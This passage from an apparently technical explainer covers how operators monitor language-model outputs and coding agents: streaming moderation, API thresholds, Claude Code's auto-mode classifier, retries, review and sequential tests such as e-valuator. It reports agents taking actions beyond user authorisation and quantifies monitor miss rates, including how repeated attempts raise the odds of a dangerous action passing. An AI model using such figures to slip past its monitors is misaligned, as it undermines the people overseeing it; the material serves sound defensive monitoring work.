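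These figures measure when the response ends, and a single check on the finished response also delays that by only 36 milliseconds. But the user starts seeing text much sooner with a buffer. At 40 tokens per second, the first chunk appears after about 0.3 seconds, whereas without streaming the whole response appears after about 4 seconds.

Stopping early also saves computation. For each test set, Yu and colleagues measured how much of an unsafe response SentGuard read before its first alarm, and how many fewer tokens the generator produced as a result.

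| Test set | Share of the response read before the alarm | Tokens saved per stopped response |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 27% | 64 |
| Safe-RLHF | 19% | 90 |
| StreamSafe | 9% | 164 |
| XSTest | 7% | 253 |
| WildGuardTest | 5% | 451 |

The savings differ mainly because the responses differ in length. On these figures, the unsafe responses in BeaverTails average about 90 tokens and those in WildGuardTest about 470.

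In ordinary traffic, stopping unsafe responses early saves a negligible number of tokens. In the service with a million responses a day, stopping the 90 unsafe responses that raise an alarm would save at most about 41,000 tokens out of the 160 million generated, at 160 tokens per response. The reason to check during generation is to limit what users see. Stopping at every alarm would also cut off some legitimate answers partway through. SentGuard raised false alarms on 7.4% of safe responses, averaged over the five test sets. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because many of the test prompts are about sensitive subjects.

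Commercial services let customers choose between holding text back for checking and showing it at once. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models, scans each chunk before release by default. In the other mode, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the user gets each chunk immediately, and the filter blocks only what comes after it has found a problem. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the same two modes and guarantees that the alarm in the faster mode comes within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is easily enough room for a dangerous instruction. Microsoft recommends this mode only where the application can remove text already on the screen.

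### Moderation services with adjustable cut-offs

Many operators use another company's verifier instead of running their own. OpenAI offers a free moderation model that gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, with high scores meaning harmful. It also returns a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and nothing happens to a flagged response unless the developer's application acts. When a response is streamed, OpenAI's interface returns the scores with it only after the generator has finished. A developer who wants to stop a response early would have to send partial text to the moderation model separately.

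Other services report levels instead of fine-grained scores. Microsoft's filters grade the severity of hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. Amazon's filters grade the confidence that a text is harmful, as AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a default method for Gemini models that uses both measures.

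| Service | What it reports | What the customer sets | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A score from 0 to 1 per category, and a flag | Any cut-off on the scores | Whatever the customer's application does |
| Microsoft | A severity level: safe, low, medium or high | The lowest severity to flag | A label, or a label and a block |
| Google Cloud | Levels of probability and severity | The lowest level to block | A block |
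| AWS | A confidence level: none, low, medium or high | The strength of the filter | A block |

A cut-off on probability alone doesn't account for severity. It could block a mild insult that is almost certainly hateful and release a half-finished recipe that has only a small chance of describing a bomb.

The names of the settings are confusing. On Bedrock, a filter strength of "low" is the loosest setting because it blocks only content classified as harmful with the highest confidence. Microsoft's "low" is the strictest because it flags everything of low severity or above, yet Microsoft's table calls it the "least restrictive". A customer should test each setting on known examples before relying on it. Some filters are also off by default, including the adjustable ones in the Gemini API, according to Google's developer guide *Safety settings*.

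The Microsoft and AWS guides to these settings give no false alarm or detection rates. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists a measure of ranking, the area under the precision-recall curve, for each category. The values range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, and OpenAI measured them on public data when it released the model in 2024. They do not include the false alarm rate at the cut-off OpenAI uses for its flag. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger the flag if it discusses harmful content, the same fault that Wan and colleagues found.

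A customer therefore has to measure the rates on its own traffic, recording alarms without acting on them. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" for this purpose, and Microsoft's option of labelling without blocking works equally well. The procedures for setting a threshold still apply, but a service with three levels of harm offers only three cut-offs. As with any coarse score, the customer may have to choose a cut-off whose false alarm rate is well below the limit it set.

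The customer also needs a rule for missing scores. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response then includes an error message, which the application has to check for. OpenAI's service can also return an error instead of scores. An application that only checks for low safety scores would treat a missing score as a pass. If the filter fails on 1% of responses at random, power falls by 1%, for example from 90% to 89.1%. The loss would be larger if the filter timed out more often on unsafe responses, which could happen if they are longer than average.

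### Classifiers on frontier models

Some developers run a streaming classifier on their most capable models. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use a plain threshold alarm. According to Lenin and colleagues, the output classifier scores every token and stops the response when its estimate of harm crosses a threshold. Anthropic's newer protection against harmful cyber use combines two verdicts instead.

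HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues' own open model, also uses more than one threshold. High scores mean safe, and the model raises an alarm if one score is 0.025 or lower, or if two scores in a row are 0.30 or lower. They found that a single threshold raised alarms on isolated dips in the score, while a rule that waits for a long run of low scores can't catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens.

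### Checks on coding agents' actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user's permission before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a language model makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic made this the default for most individual and team subscriptions in August 2026, and extended it to most of its Claude apps that autumn.

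Actions that only read files go through without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites, goes to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't get an action approved by arguing for it.

The classifier is first told to give a one-word verdict and to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Neither stage uses a numerical threshold. Anthropic controls how cautious the classifier is through the prompt's wording, and customers can edit the lists of blocked and permitted actions. An operator who builds a similar check could treat the probability of the first-stage verdict as a score and use labelled actions to set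 a threshold.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised real actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

These rates are per action. If false alarms are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.4% gives a 33% chance of at least one in a session with 100 checked actions. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 examples. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's history.

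The miss rate depends heavily on the kind of failure. Apollo Research, a safety company that worked with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher miss rate from researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich. They wrote 128 tasks, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service, and varied how precisely the user specified the target. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. Vague instructions make it hard to judge what the user has authorised, and Anthropic also found most of its misses in that judgement. Part of the gap may also come from file edits that never reach the classifier.

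A low rate of successful attacks doesn't necessarily mean the monitor is good. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing firm hired by Anthropic, ran 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, or fewer than one in 720, so the test could barely measure what the monitor added. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with its own automatic reviewer, which suggests that the reviewer contributed more. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

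### Stopping, withholding and trying again

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the generator. If the user has already seen part of the output, the application has to explain why the text stops or remove it. It can also replace the rest with a safe completion, as Lenin and colleagues suggest. Withholding a finished output avoids these problems because the user sees none of the unsafe text. In either case, a false alarm deprives the user of a legitimate answer.

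Generating a new response makes false alarms cheaper, since the next attempt will usually pass. But each attempt also gives an unsafe response another chance to get past the monitor. Suppose a malicious prompt makes the generator produce an unsafe response 90% of the time. With power of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, a single attempt delivers an unsafe response with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 = 9\%$. If the system keeps trying until a response passes, and the attempts are independent, the probability becomes

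$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 48\%.$$

Even one retry raises it from 9% to 16%, so the operator should limit the number of attempts and measure power over all of them together.

Auto mode has such a limit. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system calls the user, or ends the process if no user is present. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block, so after a false alarm it usually only has to retry. The agent can still make repeated attempts within the limit. If it tried three versions of a dangerous action and each had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would get through 43% of the time. If the classifier made the same judgement about all three, the chance would stay at 17%.

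### Sending alarms to a second check

An operator can send each alarm to a stronger verifier and act only if that verifier also flags the response. In the service with a million responses a day, the first monitor raises 9,999 false alarms and 90 true ones. Suppose the stronger verifier keeps 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones.

| | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
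|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 500 | 86 | 15% |

At \$2 per human review, the cost of reviewing falls from \$224 to about \$14 per failure caught, not counting the cost of the second verifier. The second verifier can be much more expensive per response than the first, because it reads only about 1% of the responses. If it cost 50 times as much per response, it would raise the cost of automated checking by about half. The 500 remaining false alarms still exceed the 400 a day that reviewers could handle in the earlier example. To meet that limit, the second verifier would have to keep at most 4% of the first verifier's false alarms.

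The second check can't recover the ten unsafe responses that the first one missed. The power of the pair is $0.90 \times 0.95 = 85.5\%$, which is lower than the power of the first check alone. The first threshold should therefore be loose enough to catch nearly all unsafe responses, which is how Anthropic tuned its first stage.

The calculation assumes that the second check is as accurate on flagged responses as on responses in general. This holds if the two checks make mistakes independently among safe responses and among unsafe ones, but often they don't. For example, both may flag a refusal because it mentions explosives. If the second check kept 20% of the false alarms, about 2,000 would remain, and only 4% of alarms overall would be correct. An operator should measure the second check's accuracy on responses that the first has flagged.

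In Anthropic's results for auto mode, the second stage kept about 5% (0.4/8.5) of the first stage's false alarms, 89% of its true alarms on unauthorised actions and 96% of those on data leaks. The assumed figures of 5% and 95% are therefore realistic for a well-designed second check, although its power on real failures may be lower.

A second check on streamed text can also clear a response too early. Suppose the first alarm comes at the second sentence and the stronger verifier correctly finds nothing wrong so far, but the response may still become harmful at the tenth. Under the plain rule the alarm stays on once it goes off, so the operator needs another rule for cleared responses, such as a new check whenever a later score falls below the threshold.

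The second check can only remove alarms, so a guarantee on the first check's false alarm rate also covers the pair. A guarantee on the first check's missed detections doesn't, because the second check may remove correct alarms. To limit the pair's missed detections, the operator has to run both checks together on unsafe examples.

### Sending alarms to a person

A human reviewer can judge context that a verifier lacks, but rarely as quickly as a chat user expects a response. Human review of chat therefore mostly happens after the response has been withheld or shown, and the results can determine what happens to the user's account. Review can happen earlier for an agent, which can pause until a reviewer responds.

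To test how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Turan had assumed a decline of this kind in his simulation.

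The study probably understates what careful reviewers can do. The testers weren't working on their own projects and didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Most importantly, the testers had to approve every action, and nearly all of the actions were harmless. A reviewer who sees only alarms that have passed a second check would find a real failure in about one case in seven, and so would have much more reason to pay attention.

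## Comparing a single threshold with sequential tests

A threshold alarm depends only on the lowest score, so it can't combine evidence from several steps. It treats an output with ten slightly low scores the same as one with a single slightly low score and nine excellent ones. Sequential tests such as e-valuator combine evidence across steps and can still keep the false alarm rate within a chosen limit.

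### Evidence from several mildly low scores

Suppose a verifier scores each step of an output as either 0.6 or 0.9, and the steps are independent. The probability that a step scores 0.6 is 0.5 in an unsafe output and 0.2 in a safe one.

| Score | Probability in unsafe outputs | Probability in safe outputs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 |

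The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a score points to an unsafe output. Because the steps are independent, their ratios are multiplied together. An output that scores 0.6 at every step has a ratio of 2.5 after one step, 6.25 after two, 15.6 after three and 39.1 after four. With a false alarm limit of 5%, the test raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/0.05, or 20, so it flags this output at the fourth step. A score threshold of 0.5 never raises an alarm for this output, since none of its scores is below 0.5.

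The operator could raise the threshold to 0.7, so that one score of 0.6 is enough to trigger the alarm. The three rules compare as follows for outputs with ten steps.

| Rule | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Score threshold of 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Score threshold of 0.7 | 89% | 99.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of at least 20 | 1.5% | 45% |

In this setting, a single threshold can flag either no outputs or almost all of them. The sequential test catches nearly half of the unsafe outputs with few false alarms. Among outputs with twenty steps, it catches 80% of the unsafe ones, and its false alarm rate stays low, at 2.9%.

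A sequential test usually adds less with real verifiers, because most of them read the whole output so far. A guard model that reads five turns of a conversation can lower its score at the fifth because of the first four. The test should help more when the verifier judges each piece separately. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes how chat filters that check each exchange in isolation can pass every turn of a conversation that becomes unsafe as a whole.

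Accumulating evidence can also delay an alarm, because high early scores offset later low ones. Each score of 0.9 multiplies the ratio by 0.625, so after ten such scores the ratio is 0.009. It would then take nine scores of 0.6 in a row to set off the alarm, while a threshold of 0.7 would flag the first one.

A *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the evidence fall below zero. If $r_t$ is the likelihood ratio of the score at step $t$, the test tracks

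$$G_t=\max(0,\;G_{t-1}+\log r_t), \qquad G_0=0,$$

and raises an alarm when $G_t$ reaches a limit. A long good start then leaves $G_t$ at or near zero instead of far below it. *SafeDream* (2026) uses a version of this test to detect attacks spread over several turns. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds and subtracts the average for harmless conversations. Returning to zero gives a safe output more chances to reach the limit, so a limit of $\log 20$ would no longer guarantee a false alarm rate of 5%. An operator can set the limit from safe examples instead, as for a plain threshold.

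### How e-valuator works

E-valuator, the sequential test by Sadhuka and colleagues, extends the likelihood ratio to real scores, which can take many values and depend on one another. After step $t$, it compares how probable the whole sequence of scores is in unsafe and in safe outputs:

$$M_t=\frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}(s_1,\ldots,s_t)}{p_{\text{safe}}(s_1,\ldots,s_t)}, \qquad M_0=1.$$

For scores on a continuous scale, $p$ is a probability density, so $M_t$ is a *density ratio*. This ratio does not require the scores to be independent, because it uses the sequence as a whole.

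In a safe output, this ratio has no tendency to rise or fall on average. To see why, suppose the scores up to step $t-1$ are known. The next score $s$ multiplies the ratio by $p_{\text{unsafe}}(s\mid\text{past})/p_{\text{safe}}(s\mid\text{past})$. In a safe output, $s$ occurs with probability $p_{\text{safe}}(s\mid\text{past})$. The average factor is therefore

$$\sum_s p_{\text{safe}}(s\mid\text{past})\,\frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}(s\mid\text{past})}{p_{\text{safe}}(s\mid\text{past})}=\sum_s p_{\text{unsafe}}(s\mid\text{past})=1.$$

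In the example, it is $0.2\times2.5+0.8\times0.625=1$. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a *martingale*. $M_t$ is like the money of a gambler who starts with \$1 and bets at fair odds that the output is unsafe. If the output is safe, the gambler can't expect to gain.

#### Ville's inequality

The gambler is unlikely ever to become rich by luck. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states this precisely. For a safe output,

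$$P(M_t\ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any step}) \le \alpha.$$

The proof for a 5% budget freezes the ratio as soon as it reaches 20. Stopping a fair game doesn't change its average, so the average ratio over safe outputs is still 1. If a fraction $q$ of safe outputs ever reach 20, they contribute at least $20q$ to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. Hence $20q\le1$, and $q$ is at most 5%. The argument doesn't depend on the output's length, so the operator can check after every step without knowing how many steps will follow.

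The limit of $1/\alpha$ is often stricter than necessary. De la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, derived an exact formula for the difference. For a true density ratio with limit $b$, it becomes

$$1=b\,q+V+R.$$

Here $q$ is the false alarm rate up to a chosen last step. $V$ is the average amount by which the ratio overshoots the limit, counting zero for outputs that never reach it. $R$ is the average ratio at the last step, counting only outputs that never reached the limit. Both averages are over safe outputs.

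For the ten-step example, the terms are $20\times0.0154=0.31$, $V=0.14$ and $R=0.55$. Most of the unused budget comes from $R$, because the test stops at ten steps while the ratio could still have risen. De la Peña and colleagues also show that $R$ equals the missed detection rate, which is 55% here. If no output has more than ten steps, the operator can lower the limit from 20 to 10. Power then rises from 45% to 54%, and the false alarm rate is 3.1%, still within the budget. For longer outputs, the lower limit does not guarantee that the false alarm rate stays within the budget.

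Sadhuka and colleagues found the same effect. With a budget of 50%, the limit of $1/\alpha$ gave a false alarm rate of 21% on HotpotQA, where attempts average 4.7 steps, but only 4.5% on MedQA, a set of medical questions where attempts average 2.4 steps.

#### Estimating the ratio

Nobody knows the true probabilities of score sequences, so e-valuator learns the ratio from labelled examples. At each step $t$, it trains a separate classifier $\hat f_t$ to estimate the probability that the output is safe from the scores $s_1,\ldots,s_t$. If $\hat\pi$ is the share of safe outputs in the training examples, Bayes' rule gives

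$$\hat M_t=\frac{1-\hat f_t}{\hat f_t}\times\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}.$$

For example, suppose 70% of outputs are safe and the classifier gives the current output a 20% chance of being safe. The estimated ratio is $(0.8/0.2)\times(0.7/0.3)$, or about 9.3. If the classifier had returned 70%, the ratio would be 1, because the scores would have provided no information beyond the overall rate.

Sadhuka and colleagues used logistic regression, which bases its estimate on a weighted sum of the scores. A more flexible classifier gave almost the same results on MATH. Few outputs reach the later steps, so the classifiers for those steps have fewer training examples. E-valuator keeps using the last classifier beyond the longest length at which the training data include both safe and unsafe outputs.

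Ville's inequality holds for the true ratio but may not hold for the estimate $\hat M_t$, because training the classifiers separately does not guarantee that $\hat M_t$ is a martingale. If the classifiers often overestimate the ratio on safe outputs, the false alarm rate can exceed the budget.

#### Setting the limit again on held-out examples

Sadhuka and colleagues therefore recommend a second version for most uses. It trains the classifiers on one half of the calibration set, then records the highest estimated ratio at any step for each safe output in the other half. It sets the limit from these ratios with the exact binomial procedure described above for plain thresholds, counting from the highest ratio instead of the lowest score.

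The false alarm guarantee then holds with high probability no matter how poor the classifiers are, and bad estimates only reduce power. For short, we call the two versions the *anytime* version, which has a limit of $1/\alpha$, and the *recalibrated* version.

Recalibrated e-valuator and a threshold set from labelled examples thus have the same kind of guarantee. The difference is that the threshold alarm compares the raw score with the limit, while e-valuator compares a learned summary of all the scores so far.

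### E-valuator's results on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and three sets of questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). On three of the six, agents used tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 gave a probability of success after each tool call. On the other three, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned step by step, and a process reward model scored the steps. The researchers calibrated every method on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 50 random splits.

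Their clearest result is on HotpotQA with a budget of 40%.

| Monitor | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Score threshold equal to the budget | 60% | 84% |
| Score threshold set from labelled examples | 12% | 36% |
| Recalibrated e-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator caught more than twice as many failures as the threshold set from labelled examples, and both stayed within the false-alarm limit. However, the threshold's false-alarm rate was less than a third of that limit, so the two monitors were compared at quite different false-alarm rates.

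About 19 points of the 42-point gap in power come from the low threshold. To see this, suppose an operator picked one of the two thresholds at random for each output, using the higher one 40% of the time. The false alarm rate would be 31%, the same as e-valuator's, and the power would be $0.6\times36\%+0.4\times84\%$, or 55%, compared with 36% for the lower threshold alone. The remaining 23 points are the most that e-valuator can have gained by making better use of the scores at this false alarm rate.

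E-valuator's advantage was less consistent on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and AIME. The threshold set from labelled examples again stayed within the budget, and its power was lower than or equal to e-valuator's.

The researchers also used the monitors to stop failing attempts early. On MATH, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 58% of the problems without a monitor. When e-valuator stopped the attempts it flagged, the model solved 50%, using 81% of the tokens. Monitoring with raw or recalibrated scores took more than 95% of the tokens to reach the same accuracy. Because this comparison includes every attempt, it reflects both missed failures, which use up tokens, and false alarms, which lower accuracy.

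### Results that favour a simple threshold

Schirmer and colleagues compared e-valuator with the threshold alarm, using the same scores and calibration set for both. They ran the comparison on solutions to MATH problems by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, the single responses in FineHarm, and the conversations in the Red Teaming data. They tested both versions of e-valuator and thresholds set by conformal risk control and the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound.

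On MATH, the recalibrated version and the Hoeffding-Bentkus threshold had about the same power. On FineHarm, both thresholds had higher power than e-valuator. On the Red Teaming data, the recalibrated version had the highest power. The thresholds raised alarms earlier than e-valuator on MATH and the harmful texts.

A news summary of the study, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, gives approximate figures for a budget of 20%. The threshold in these figures comes from conformal risk control.

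| Data | Power, threshold | Power, e-valuator | Delay, threshold | Delay, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

At this budget, the two designs have nearly equal power on three of the four datasets. The exception is the Red Teaming data, where the threshold missed 68% of the harmful conversations and e-valuator missed 46%.

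The conformal threshold has a small advantage in this comparison because its guarantee is weaker than that of recalibrated e-valuator. The Hoeffding-Bentkus threshold is the closer match, although its bound is slightly stricter than necessary.

Schirmer and colleagues also found that the anytime version's guarantee failed on Mistral's solutions, where the false alarm rate exceeded the budget at both 5% and 10%. The guarantee requires the true ratio, so the likely cause is error in the estimated ratio. Mistral solves only 26% of the problems, so the classifiers had few correct solutions to learn from.

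Sadhuka and colleagues had a similar problem monitoring chess games, which often have more than 50 moves. For small budgets, the anytime version raised too many false alarms, which they attribute to estimation error in long games. They also tried a randomised form of Ville's inequality, which lowers the limit by a random factor at the last step, but it exceeded its budget on MMLU-Pro and AIME. An operator should therefore check the limit of $1/\alpha$ on safe outputs before relying on it.

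### Why the two studies disagree

#### Strong and weak verifiers

Accumulating scores helps most when each score is weak evidence. If a single low score almost proves that an output is unsafe, further scores add little.

The verifiers in Sadhuka and colleagues' experiments were fairly weak. Their AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failure as more suspicious than a random success, ranged from 0.59 on MMLU-Pro to 0.70 on MedQA when averaged over all steps, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In the other study, monitors using a process reward model caught about 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions with a false alarm rate near 30%. If the lowest scores of safe and unsafe solutions were normally distributed with equal spread, those rates would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.90. The AUROCs from the two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Sadhuka and colleagues' averages include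 scores from early steps, when little has happened yet.

Schirmer and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The verifier trained for FineHarm separates safe from harmful responses almost perfectly, and e-valuator adds nothing there. Llama Guard is much weaker on the Red Teaming data, where e-valuator gains 22 points of power. These datasets also differ in their labels and number of steps, so the pattern is only suggestive.

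*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) provides better evidence because it changes one component at a time. It measures how many tokens a detector takes to detect the start of a hallucination, and compares all detectors at the same rate of false alarms per token. A linear classifier that judged each token separately took 31 tokens on average for the cases it caught. A nonlinear classifier that also judged each token separately took 18, and a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, took 11 to 13. Accumulating information across tokens accounted for about a quarter of the total improvement, and most of the rest came from a better score for each token. An operator with a weak verifier may therefore gain more by replacing it than by adding a sequential test.

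#### Coarse scores

The threshold's false alarm rate on HotpotQA was far below its budget, probably because of ties among the verifier's written probabilities. Ties are less common with E-valuator because it combines several scores into one ratio, which can differ between two outputs with the same lowest score.

The process reward model and the guard models in Schirmer and colleagues' study give probabilities on a fine scale, so their thresholds could get closer to the budget. This removes one of e-valuator's advantages.

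#### Scores that change with the step

Unlike a single threshold, e-valuator can treat the same score differently at different steps, because it has a classifier for each one.

Some of e-valuator's gain may come from this and not from accumulation. Sadhuka and colleagues report that on MATH it raised many of its alarms right after the first action, when there was only one score and nothing to accumulate. A separate threshold for each step, which Schirmer and colleagues suggest as future work, might then work nearly as well. The operator would still have to set the thresholds so that together they stay within the false alarm budget for the whole output.

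#### The cost in labelled examples

A threshold alarm can use every safe output in the calibration set to choose its threshold, while e-valuator by default uses only half of them to choose its limit. For a 5% false-alarm budget with 95% confidence, this raises the minimum number of safe outputs from 59 to 118.

The default settings of Sadhuka and colleagues' software require even more safe outputs. With a 5% budget, the half that sets the limit needs at least the 116 mentioned earlier, so the total is about 232. With a 1% budget, that half needs 765, so the total is about 1,530. A conformal threshold for a 1% budget needs only 99, although its guarantee is weaker.

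E-valuator also needs unsafe examples to train its classifiers. When failures are rare, most of these would have to come from deliberate attacks. The recalibrated version's false alarm guarantee would still hold, because its limit depends only on safe outputs. But the classifiers would learn how scores fall during those attacks and might miss failures that develop differently.

Given enough data, this drawback is small. In an experiment with 5,000 attempts on MATH problems, Sadhuka and colleagues found that the size of the calibration set made little difference to the average results. With only 100 labelled attempts, the false alarm rate and power varied more from one split to the next. They conclude that a few hundred attempts are enough, but failures on MATH were not rare, even though more than half of the attempts were correct.

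#### Two ways to measure speed

The results on speed also conflict. Schirmer and colleagues found that thresholds raise alarms earlier, while Sadhuka and colleagues found that e-valuator usually does. This may be partly due to how each group treated failures that the monitor never caught.

Schirmer and colleagues leave missed failures out of the average delay, so a monitor that catches only the obvious, early failures can have a low average. One way to include the misses is to count each as a delay of 100%, since the generator runs to the end. For the threshold on the Red Teaming data, this gives an average delay of $0.32\times26\%+0.68\times100\%$, or 76%.

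| Data | Threshold, misses included | E-valuator, misses included |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 48% | 52% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 61% |
| FineHarm | 14% | 14% |
| Red Teaming | 76% | 76% |

The threshold's large lead in speed disappears on the Red Teaming data. On MATH, where the two monitors have almost equal power, the threshold keeps a lead of four to six percentage points.

The threshold may still have been faster on the harmful conversations that both monitors caught. If e-valuator caught the 32% that the threshold caught, and just as early, its alarms on a further 22% would have to come 97% of the way through the conversation on average to produce its overall delay of 55%. This is possible if nearly all of those alarms came at the last turn, but e-valuator was more likely also somewhat slower on the shared cases, as a test that needs several signals often is. In the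 two-score example, the likelihood ratio takes eleven steps to flag half of the unsafe outputs.

Detection delay can differ greatly depending on whether it includes missed cases. Itkin's fastest detectors needed 11 to 13 tokens for the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. With the misses included, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

Sadhuka and colleagues instead report how many steps, on average, a monitor lets a failed attempt run. On HotpotQA with a 40% budget, the average was 3.2 steps for e-valuator and 4.3 for the threshold set from labelled examples. On MATH, the averages were 5.5 and 6.8. E-valuator had the lower average on every dataset except AIME. Sadhuka and colleagues don't state how they counted attempts that never raised an alarm.

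The HotpotQA figures suggest that missed failures count at their full length. Attempts there average 4.7 steps, and the threshold's average is 4.3. If that average covered only the failures the threshold caught, nearly all of its alarms would have come at the end. If it also includes the 64% that the threshold missed, 4.3 is unsurprising. E-valuator would then look faster partly because it misses fewer failures, even if its alarms came no earlier on the failures that both monitors caught. Excluding misses can favour the monitor with lower power, and counting them at full length favours the one with higher power, so each study's conclusion about speed could be correct for its own measure.

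### Which design to use

For most operators, a single threshold is the better starting point. It needs no unsafe examples to meet a false alarm budget, adds almost no computation and is easy to explain to a reviewer. It is especially useful when one step can do serious damage, as with an agent's command, because the damage could happen while a sequential test waits for more evidence. It also suits long outputs that may go wrong suddenly after a good start, and verifiers that already take the whole output into account.

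Recalibrated e-valuator is worth trying if the verifier is weak, its scores are coarse or it judges each step separately. The outputs should have several steps, and the operator should have at least a few hundred labelled outputs, including many failures. Long conversations are a natural candidate, given the Red Teaming results. The gain has to justify later alarms. The delay matters less if a person reviews the whole conversation afterwards than if the user reads each reply immediately.

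The anytime version has a narrower use. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest it for agents that may run for an arbitrary number of steps or never finish. But in the chess experiment, estimation errors caused too many false alarms on long runs, so testing it on long safe runs is essential before deployment.

An operator can compare both designs on its own labelled outputs instead of relying on published results. Once the verifier's scores are available, Sadhuka and colleagues' experiments take less than a minute on a laptop, so this comparison needs little computation. It should use the same actual false alarm rate for both designs and count missed failures when measuring delay.

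A system can also run both monitors and raise an alarm when either one does. If each has a false alarm rate of at most 2.5%, the combined rate is at most 5%, regardless of how the two depend on each other. The threshold can catch sudden failures while e-valuator catches gradual ones. Each monitor has to meet a stricter false alarm limit than it would alone, so the combination only helps if the two catch substantially different failures.

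## Monitors that use history, forecasts or several signals

Instead of comparing each score with one fixed threshold or using a sequential test, an operator can vary the threshold by step, use a score that reflects earlier events or likely later ones, or base an alarm on several scores. Most of these monitors still apply a final threshold, which the operator has to set from labelled examples.

### Thresholds that change with the step

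How unusual a score of 0.75 is can depend on the step. Suppose safe outputs score 0.80 on average at step 1, when the verifier has little text to judge, and 0.95 at step 10, when their scores also vary less. A fixed threshold low enough to allow normal scores at step 1 would then miss a drop to 0.75 at step 10, even though hardly any safe output scores that low at that step.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), a study of alarms for robots, points out that the normal level of risk differs between moving freely, touching an object, grasping it and putting it down. A text verifier's normal score may also differ between parts of an output, for example if it gives lower scores to the calculations in a solution than to the opening restatement of the problem.

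Longer outputs can also have a higher false alarm rate, because they are checked at more steps. Suppose half of all safe outputs have 5 steps and half have 20, and each step independently has a 0.4% chance of scoring below the threshold. The false alarm rate is 2.0% for the short outputs and 7.7% for the long ones. The average of 4.8% is within a 5% limit, but long outputs trigger false alarms almost four times as often. Lowering the threshold at later steps narrows this gap. If short and long outputs score alike at the steps they share, this can't give short outputs the higher rate, because long outputs are checked at all the same steps and more.

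#### A band built from safe outputs

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) use only successful runs to set a changing threshold for robots. Their method has four steps, and high scores indicate safety.

1. Split the safe calibration outputs into two parts. Park and colleagues put 30% in one part and 70% in the other.
2. In the smaller part, compute the average score $\mu_t$ at each step $t$ and a spread $\sigma_t$. The spread is the largest distance from the average at that step, after leaving out the most unusual outputs.
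3. For each output in the larger part, find the worst drop relative to the spread:
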